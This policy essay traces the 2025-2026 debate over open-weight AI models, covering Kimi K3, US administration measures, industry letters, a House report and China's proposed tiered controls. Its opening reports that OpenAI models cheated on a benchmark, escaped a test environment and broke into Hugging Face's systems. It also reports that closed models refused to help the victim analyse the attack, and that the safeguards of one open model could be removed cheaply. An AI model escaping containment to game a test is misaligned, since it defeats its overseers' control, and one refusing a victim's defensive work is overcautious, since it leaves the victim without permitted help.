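A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of open models an example to cite. OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and entered the company's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse records of the attack, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the company turned to open models that it could run itself, and relied on a Chinese one for the investigation.

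When Nvidia launched an alliance for open and secure AI that month, it made the general argument that defenders who can't inspect and adapt a model, or run it on their own machines, may lose access to it just when they need to act quickly. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, but the Hugging Face case shows that the problem is real. Safeguards meant to stop criminals had stopped a victim because they could not tell the two apart, and neither could GLM-5.2.

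Safety advocates have a partial answer. A closed developer can vet its customers and give trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That works for organisations that apply in advance, but a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. Advocates can also reply that reading attack records does not require a frontier model. If an open model several months behind the leaders was good enough for Hugging Face, then Hugging Face's experience supports keeping existing open models available more than publishing the best closed ones.

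The attack shows that a closed model can cause serious harm when its developer fails to contain it, so keeping weights private is not enough to ensure safety. But OpenAI could change or shut down the models involved, while nobody could do that to every copy of an open model.

Outside scrutiny is a stronger benefit, and safety researchers themselves depend on it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". AISI uses open weights in some of its safety work. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, without needing anything from Zhipu. To measure the full abilities of American closed models, it had to use versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get.

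Amodei disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question. But tests of a model's abilities can't easily measure how quickly thousands of hospitals and small businesses will install security patches. Defenders probably have better prospects in software than in biology.

### Release by degrees, controls in hardware and agreement with China

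Some researchers looked for a position between releasing all model weights and keeping frontier models closed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed that developers open a model in stages, and only as far as they can show is safe. They would exempt most models. Some of the ten most popular open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so it makes little sense to apply the same rules to all of them.

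Özcan and colleagues also identified the main difficulty with their plan, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. They found no common standard for such decisions, and noted that China's rules on generative AI dealt more with controlling content than with testing for new dangers. Without a shared standard, staged release puts careful developers at a disadvantage and lets careless ones determine how long the delay lasts.

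Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, was more worried about restriction. He cited R1 as evidence that limiting access cannot by itself prevent capable models from appearing elsewhere. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so for much of the world a downloaded model is the most realistic way to have AI under local control. He argued that if Western governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies and unsupervised providers.

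His evidence for this comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden AI tools at work. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models. In that case, someone who wants AI for a clinic could use an older open model.

Gomes would keep weights open and put safeguards into the chips that run them. A chip could, for example, produce a secure record of what it runs or limit how much computing unverified users can do. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. He acknowledged that older chips lack these features and that such monitoring could threaten civil liberties. Existing chips already run models like GLM-5.3, so his plan would mainly affect future models that need new hardware.

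Both plans, like Amodei's, would work much better if China took part. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party, and he thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. Zhipu's two-week delay is a small sign that a Chinese company can see a reason for caution, but the delay was voluntary and the company still published the weights.

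Advocates disagree most about what to do until such an agreement exists. Amodei would try to keep China behind by restricting chips and large-scale distillation, but those restrictions also make China less likely to trust American proposals. Max Tegmark considers the race itself the greater danger. Toner's approach doesn't require a treaty, because American companies can help defenders whatever China decides, but it offers the least protection against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

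## Whether the new alliances held when Kimi K3 appeared in 2026

In July 2026, safety advocates were still debating how to use the delay between closed and open models when Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, appeared to shorten it again. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. R1 had caused a similar shock eighteen months earlier. But American companies had since built products on Chinese open models, so a restriction would now take away tools they used every day.

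### How close Kimi K3 came, and at what price

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, called it the largest open-weights model so far. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of code for the front end, the part of a website that users see. Moonshot said the model trailed both overall.

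Estimates of Kimi K3's lag behind the best American models ran from three months to about six. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, put it at three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four and probably six, and warned that a month of lag meant more than before because models were improving faster. That spring, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. So the gap had probably narrowed, but it had not closed, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in hacking.

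Kimi K3's price was less of a shock than R1's. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the latter was nearly seven times R1's output price. Axios put Kimi K3's cost roughly 40% below that of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model it outranked in a general test of text. R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's o1-preview. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom thezvi quotes, thought Kimi K3 was roughly in line with the existing trend, but predicted that people would treat it as another DeepSeek moment anyway.

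Moonshot also ran short of computing power, as DeepSeek had. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot use hardware that other companies had already paid for. Most of that hardware would belong to hosting companies, many of them American, because few users can run a model of this size themselves. Those hosts were also the easiest target for any American restriction.

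### The argument inside the administration

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its unnamed sources described four measures officials had considered in 2025, all short of an outright ban.

| Measure | Who considered it | Effect on weights already in the United States |
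|---|---|---|
| Add several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List | Commerce Department | None directly, because the list restricts exports to them |
| Issue a warning about Chinese laboratories | National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office | Discourages use without forbidding it |
| Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | White House | Makes hosting risky, perhaps too risky to offer |
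| Use powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Commerce Department | Could restrict use, depending on the final rule |

Axios wrote that an Entity List designation would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That overstates what the list does, although a listing might scare American businesses away. The hosting order could have come closer to a ban. Nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a model's weights, so few companies could honestly have guaranteed that a Chinese model was secure.

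Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four measures, according to Axios. Earlier reports had attributed DeepSeek's stalled listing to the White House's wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but both reasons may have mattered. Axios' account suggests that open models had more effective defenders inside the administration in 2025 than the DeepSeek episode alone revealed. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared, and the hawks had become more vocal.

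David Sacks had given up the title of AI czar but still advised the White House, and he also invested in AI. On 17 July he called Kimi K3's results "concerning" and blamed American policy, including bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Two days later he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks shared the hawks' fear of losing to China but drew the opposite conclusion about regulation, and he thought the immediate threat to open models came from American companies.

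The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, tried to satisfy both sides. In an interview on 21 July, he said that the administration supported open-source models but could impose sanctions on foreign developers that stole from American ones, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, claimed that Moonshot had built a covert platform to distil Anthropic's Fable model, which Quartz (2026) reported alongside the allegation about banned Nvidia chips. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation, writing that it "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" (quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

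China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Independent observers mostly thought distillation had helped Moonshot but did not explain its success. Lambert judged that distillation's contribution was relatively small at most. thezvi thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". Even Dean Ball, who worked for OpenAI, did not believe distillation could explain away the model's performance.

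The distinction between fair and unfair distillation was useful to the administration whatever the facts about Moonshot, because it let officials punish a Chinese company for how it had made a model without saying that publishing models was wrong. But sanctions on Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3's weights, which the company published on 27 July, five days after Kratsios's accusation.

A White House official dismissed the reports of a ban as "baseless speculation". A framework dated 31 July allowed American companies to submit closed models voluntarily for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text disclaimed any restriction on open models after their release. Chan said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition" from Chinese models. This was awkward for anyone who had supported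 review as a way to stay safely ahead, because American companies were under pressure to submit their closed models while Moonshot had published a rival model without submitting anything.

### Dean Ball's case against open weights

Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote the most widely discussed attack on open models that July in a post about Kimi K3. He called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Companies' funding for frontier models depends on the profits they expect to make. If a nearly equal model is free to download, hosting companies will compete until its price is close to the cost of running it, and closed developers will have to lower their own prices. Investors then expect smaller profits and put less money into the next model.

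Ball also argued that a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism". Once private companies could not recover the cost of training, he thought, the state would provide AI as public infrastructure, which is how he understood China's proposal. He called that prospect a "dystopian hellscape".

Lambert accepted Ball's first argument, that strong open models leave closed laboratories with less to reinvest, though he did not expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. He welcomed a somewhat slower frontier because he thought it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, while cheap models would speed up the spread of AI through the rest of the economy. The usual positions were reversed, with a campaigner for open models welcoming a slower frontier and an employee of a closed developer objecting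 to it. People who, like Max Tegmark, regard the race itself as the danger might even see Ball's first argument as a point in favour of open weights, except that open weights also spread whatever the leaders have built.

The second argument is weaker. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that Ball had misunderstood how markets create value. Moonshot, for example, gives away its weights but sells subscriptions and API access, and was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba also have commercial reasons to pay for open models. Ball could reply that these companies may not pay enough to keep open models at the frontier. Supporters of American open models had said much the same when they asked for public money, but they wanted subsidies alongside private development, not a state monopoly.

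Ball also angered critics with a remark about policy. 0dev's *OpenAI Executive's Criticism of Kimi K3 Open-Sourcing Sparks Silicon Valley Debate* summarised it as a suggestion that the government could use regulatory risk to deter American companies from adopting Chinese models. The critics took it as a request for protection from a large closed laboratory. But saying what a government could or probably will do is different from recommending it, and Lambert described Ball as personally supportive of open models. The remark was sensible as a prediction, because the hosting order that officials had considered in 2025 would have worked the same way, by leaving companies unsure about the later consequences of using a Chinese model.

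### A letter that did not mention China

The industry responded on 24 July with Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training it themselves, keep prices down through competition, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories asked the government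 to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or Kimi K3, although the threatened ban on Chinese models prompted it. This omission made it much easier to sign. The letter argues against a general ban on open weights, which hardly anyone in the administration was proposing. A hawk who wanted to ban only Chinese models could have agreed with nearly every sentence, and so could a company that relied on them.

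The signatories were a mixed group. They included Palantir, a defence contractor, and CrowdStrike, which had warned in 2025 that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Foreign companies also signed despite the word "American" in the title. Mistral is French, and Lenovo, which joined later, is a computer maker with roots in Beijing.

The letter describes distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but acknowledges that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them. Kratsios had made almost the same distinction two days earlier. Neither he nor the signatories explained which distillation is unlawful, although the whole dispute with Chinese developers depended on that question. A company could therefore sign whether it believed Moonshot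 had stolen from Anthropic or merely broken a contract.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also signed. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The total passed 270 the next day, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter with a list of signatories that does not include Anthropic.

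Start-ups sent a separate, much more direct letter. Nearly 200 companies in the newly formed Little Tech Association asked President Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, not to cut off Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. They wanted targeted safeguards, which the association's director, Harry Godfrey, described as "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". The start-up investor Y Combinator signed both letters.

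One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would cause hundreds of companies to "instantly die" and would be "great for Anthropic". The second claim is more plausible than the first, because start-ups that lost Kimi K3 would still have had American and European open models, and most could have paid for closed ones. Their costs would have risen, though, and some with thin margins might have failed. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also argued on security grounds that restrictions would make Chinese models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else".

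### How much commercial interest explains

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, did not believe the companies' public reasons for opposing a ban, and pointed out that everyone who spoke against one had a business interest in preventing it. Axios likewise suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

| Company | How it earns money from AI | Position that commercial interest predicts | What it did |
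|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips that run any model | Against restrictions | Promoted the letter |
| Replit | Builds a coding service on other companies' models | Against restrictions | Signed, and opposed a ban by name |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Rent out computing power and host many models | Against restrictions | Signed |
| Google | Sells closed models and also rents out computing power | Unclear | Signed after the first release |
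| OpenAI | Sells closed models | For restrictions | Signed after the first release |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | For restrictions | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |

The prediction works well for companies that sell chips, hosting or products built on other people's models, but it fails for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most to gain from a ban. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may have opposed a ban because it feared giving the government more power to decide which models companies can offer. The government had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models that June, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's interests could have explained support for a ban just as easily, so they don't explain much about its choice.

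Signing the letter also committed OpenAI to little. In March 2025 the company had asked the government to ban Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks. Its president, Greg Brockman, now said that "having more models is a good thing" and that he had not taken part in any talks with officials about a ban. According to Forlini, he did not directly oppose one. The letter did not mention China, so OpenAI could have signed it without changing its 2025 position.

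Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position. Amodei had explicitly rejected a ban but disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. The Next Web nevertheless reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. Axios' source close to the administration went further, saying that leading laboratories or their allies came every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source gave no names that outsiders could check. If the account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with both companies' public statements. Amodei did support chip controls, limits on distillation and mandatory tests, which would also hinder his competitors.

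None of this makes the stated reasons false. Hugging Face did need an open model during its break-in, and Amodei had worried about irreversible releases long before Kimi K3. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) argues that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate deliberately shallow. The letter is fair evidence for that complaint, because it avoids the one question Washington was considering.

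A smaller group did address the question and wanted neither a ban nor free entry. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and letting American businesses use those that passed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also in Just Security, argued for combining testing with targeted restrictions on Chinese models. These plans resemble Amodei's and have the same limit: tests can keep a dangerous model out of American products, but they can't stop a criminal from downloading the weights and using them.

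### From a warning to a bill

By early December 2026 the administration had not banned Chinese open models. Of the four measures from 2025, it had come closest to the mildest, an official warning. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory. Its main charge, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), is that six leading Chinese developers ran industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

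Three security agencies now backed an accusation that had previously come mostly from the companies concerned and from political appointees. The accusation was still about how the developers had made their models, so a business that ran Qwen on its own servers learned little from it about whether Qwen was safe to run.

Congress was meanwhile working on a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This was a large change from Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, twenty months earlier, which would have made it nearly impossible for Americans to publish a model.

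### The House report of November 2026

The hawks stated their new position most fully in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report released on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China. The report was the work of the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They had begun their inquiry in April, so the report was not a reaction to Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax.

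The committees used three American companies as case studies and requested documents, written answers and briefings from each. They also heard classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. These sources gave them information that no outsider had. The committees said the three companies are examples, and they can't be used to judge how common the practice is. Some of the AI developers they consulted also compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

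Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model.

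DoorDash, which had signed the July letter, told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. The threshold is low:

25 families × $5,000 = $125,000

DoorDash may have spent far more than this minimum, but the number of model families shows how readily its engineers try Chinese models, not how heavily the company relies on them.

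From this and other evidence the committees drew five main findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but the use is hard to track because nobody needs a contract to download a file. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site over the previous year.
2. Companies choose these models for their cost, their flexibility and their near-frontier quality. The best American open model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
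3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
4. Beijing supports open release as a deliberate way to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

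The second finding matters most for the hawks' position because it is a concession that American businesses had good reasons for their choice. In April 2025 Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China had described DeepSeek mainly as a spy, a censor and a thief. According to the committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the later inquiry also examined whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

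The fourth finding depends on a comparison with Huawei. Small American telephone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that models are harder to trace than equipment, and Composer 2 shows that they are right. But models are also easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could abandon most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. The evidence supports the warning about hidden use much better than the warning about years of expensive removal.

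The committees did not find much money going to China either. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported the committees' view that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The committees also found that the Chinese military was seeking systems based on DeepSeek and other open models, including some from families that American companies use. That is a good reason to worry about what those models do for the Chinese military, but it doesn't make Airbnb's copy of Qwen any more dangerous, just as the ChatBIT project had not made Llama dangerous to Americans.

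The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups, the first headed "Build the American Alternative". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The chairmen wanted an American open-weights initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

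Exclusion and competition had looked like rival strategies after R1, but here the same two hawks recommended both. The strategies are compatible because a purchasing rule protects government systems but leaves Airbnb free to use Qwen. Airbnb will switch only if an American model is as good and as cheap, and then it will not need an order. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that the report mattered because it identified the risks of not competing seriously in cheap open models.

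The plan is less coherent on safety. In their fifth finding, the committees reported that the safeguards on Zhipu's newest model could be weakened for about $4,400, after which it refused between 3% and 6% of dangerous requests instead of roughly 95%. Someone could do the same to an American open model. If the initiative produced one as capable as Zhipu's, it would reduce American dependence on China but not the danger of misuse, and a better model would increase that danger. Safety advocates who had long agreed with Moolenaar about chips had reason to be uneasy about this part of his programme.

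### China's own debate about open release

Whether the United States needs an alternative depends partly on how long Chinese developers keep publishing open models. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot's announcement, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in a speech in Shanghai. Lambert took this as the first direct commitment to open models from a senior Chinese leader. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, soon announced that it would publish one with 2.4 trillion weights.

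*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes the policy mainly to China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing weights lets foreign developers improve Chinese models on their own hardware, and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. It also lets the government, banks and the army run a model offline, with no foreign supplier who could cut them off.

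Chinese scholars make their own version of the argument from standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The evidence that developers switch models within months weakens this hope as much as it weakens the American one.

Beijing was also considering limits. In May, at a meeting held by a court under China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government. The most advanced open models would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers would generally not publish technology that bears directly on national security. By July, the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced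 models.

Some scholars wanted stricter limits. Huang Li proposed a list of models that developers could not publish at all, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Under that rule Zhipu probably could not have published GLM-5.3. A senior engineer at Zhipu was less worried, and told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced Chinese models changed little, because few people had enough computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which had enough, already had stronger models. In mid-August Cheung and Wang thought Beijing would probably adopt some form of tiered control, but the government had not yet made it law.

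Kimi K3's weights were already out, so no such control could recall them. But Chen's proposal would require developers of future frontier models to pass a security assessment before publishing them. That would give Beijing a chance to stop a release, a chance Washington does not have with American open models.

Americans who worry about dependence could take these discussions as a sign that the supply of free Chinese models might end. Safety advocates had more reason to welcome them, because their plans had always needed China to hold back its most dangerous models, and a security assessment is at least a way to do that. But Beijing could also use such assessments just to keep its best models for itself.

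### Who stood with whom

The positions of early 2025 and late 2026 compare as follows.

| Issue | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Hawks and safety advocates for; Nvidia against | The same, with the administration divided |
| Chinese models in government | Hawks and several states for exclusion | Hawks still for it, with a ban on DeepSeek already law at the Pentagon |
| Chinese models in private business | Hawley for a ban; open-source and civil-liberties groups against | Start-ups, Replit and Anthropic openly against a general ban; House hawks for limits in federal contracts and critical infrastructure |
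| More American open models | Open-source advocates, joined by Eric Schmidt and some other hawks | Also the administration and the two House chairmen |
| Limits on the release of dangerous models | Safety advocates for; open-source advocates against | Much the same, with Anthropic the best-known company in favour |
| Action against covert distillation | OpenAI and House hawks for | Also Anthropic and the administration; the July letter's signatories accept it for "unlawful" copying |

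Hawks and safety advocates remained allied on hardware and distillation. They had moved apart on open weights, because leading hawks now wanted the government to help produce strong American models that anyone could download. This made the hawks allies of open-source advocates, but the two groups disagreed about Chinese models. Moolenaar wanted American open models so that companies would stop using Qwen and Kimi, while the start-ups wanted to keep using them.

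## How much of the realignment DeepSeek caused

Leading hawks began to back American open models after DeepSeek released R1, but this doesn't prove that R1 persuaded them. President Trump took office on the day of the release. Advocates had been arguing for American open models since 2024, and some of the companies that took up the argument stood to profit from it. Two theories, one from law and one from political science, help separate these causes because they suggest which positions should change easily and which should last.

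### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how people who disagree about basic values can still agree on laws. His answer was the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same outcome, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on deeper principles. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine, without deciding which reason is right.

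Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI. They wanted people worried about AI's present harms to campaign with people worried about much more powerful future systems wherever both groups favored the same policy. One example was caution about publishing AI research, which some would support to prevent crime and others because they feared the open development of advanced AI. But they warned that such an agreement might "suddenly break down", because the parties never examine their different reasons and so don't know which new fact would make one of them leave.

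Before R1, hawks and safety advocates agreed on withholding the strongest weights and on limiting chip exports. Such an agreement should last only as long as each side still has a reason to support it.

| Shared policy | Camp | What R1 did to the camp's reason | Whether the camp's own aim now favoured the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold strong weights | Hawks | Weakened it, except at the frontier | Yes, because American open models could reduce dependence on China |
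| Withhold strong weights | Safety advocates | Weakened it, except at the frontier | No |
| Limit chip exports | Hawks | Raised doubts about it | Not for most hawks |
| Limit chip exports | Safety advocates | Raised doubts about it | No |

R1 weakened both camps' reasons for withholding weights about equally, but the camps had different aims. Publishing American models now seemed to serve the hawks' aims, but it would do little for the other camp's aim of preventing severe harm. The agreement broke because hawks had gained a reason to publish weights, as well as losing part of their reason to withhold them.

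Sunstein's idea therefore explains why the agreement on weights was fragile, but only if we know what each camp believed and wanted. It explains the timing less well, because the agreement broke down gradually. Eric Schmidt changed his advice within eight days of R1's release, while John Moolenaar and his fellow chairman did not recommend an American open-weights initiative until November 2026.

The agreement on chips is also harder to explain than the table suggests. Chip limits lose some of their value if Americans give away strong models, so hawks who wanted to publish more should have cared less about chips. In practice, American companies kept their best models closed, so hawks did not have to choose. Supporters of the controls could also respond to R1 by saying that it was too early to judge the policy. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service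 DeepSeek*, reported that Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have a serious effect. By December 2026 those two years were almost over, so supporters could not use that explanation for much longer.

### Which beliefs change first

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last for decades. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, described an updated version with Christopher Weible. It sorts people's beliefs into three layers:

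- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field, such as water policy in California. They include views on whose welfare counts and how serious a problem is, and they are also very hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern details such as particular rules and budgets. People revise these on much less evidence.

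An advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their efforts. Members of opposing coalitions can still agree on secondary matters. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who want to build and people who want to preserve the land might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. Hawks and safety advocates agreed in a similar way. They had different aims and limited coordination, so they were closer to two coalitions with some shared demands than to one alliance.

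On this theory, aims should stay the same while methods change. That is broadly what happened, since both camps kept their aims and hawks changed their view of how open models could serve their own aims.

It would be circular to call open release a secondary belief only because hawks changed their minds about it, since no evidence could then contradict the theory. Statements from before R1 avoid this problem. Michael McCaul, a leading hawk, promised in May 2024 that his export bill would leave open models alone, which suggests that restricting them was never central to his aims. By contrast, the freedom to publish was central for open-source advocates, who kept defending it even as they changed their arguments.

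According to Sabatier, major policy change usually requires a shock, but a shock alone is not enough. Shocks can come from outside the field, like a change of government, or from inside it, like an oil spill in petroleum policy. They can make people reconsider their beliefs, but their most important effect is to shift attention and resources, sometimes enough for a minority coalition to take over. R1 was a shock from inside AI policy, and Trump's arrival was a shock from outside. *Foreign policy change from an advocacy coalition framework perspective* treats leaders and external shocks as separate causes of change, but here a new leader and a new model arrived on the same day. The framework gives reason to expect change after either, but it can't show which mattered more.

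R1 changed the argument in Washington more than it changed the law. Developers were free to publish weights both before R1 and under the Action Plan. The plan's main change to open-weights policy was to drop NTIA's procedure for restricting weights later.

The framework also suggests that people will interpret new information in ways that support what they already believe. The early reactions to R1 fit this well. Meyer reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said publicly that R1 proved Trump right to repeal Biden's AI order. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took it as a reason to consider more chip controls. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that those controls were making Chinese companies more competitive. If R1 had changed many minds, we would expect more people to have contradicted their earlier advice.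 Schmidt and OpenAI's Sam Altman did, but they were unusual.

### A new president on the day of the release

Trump's first moves on AI came too early for the panic over DeepSeek to have caused them.

| Date in January 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 | Trump announces a large private investment in AI infrastructure |
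| 23 | Trump signs a new order on American leadership in AI |
| 27 | Technology shares fall, and Trump comments on DeepSeek |

The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms when Trump revoked Biden's order. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) noted that the move "had been previewed for several months", so R1 did not prompt it. Sacks used DeepSeek to justify a decision Trump had already made. Sacks's justification was also weak. He complained that Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar, but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

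In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) announced a $500 billion infrastructure project, all of it privately funded. Two days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that also called for the AI Action Plan. The administration had therefore committed itself to lighter regulation, more construction and American leadership before share prices fell.

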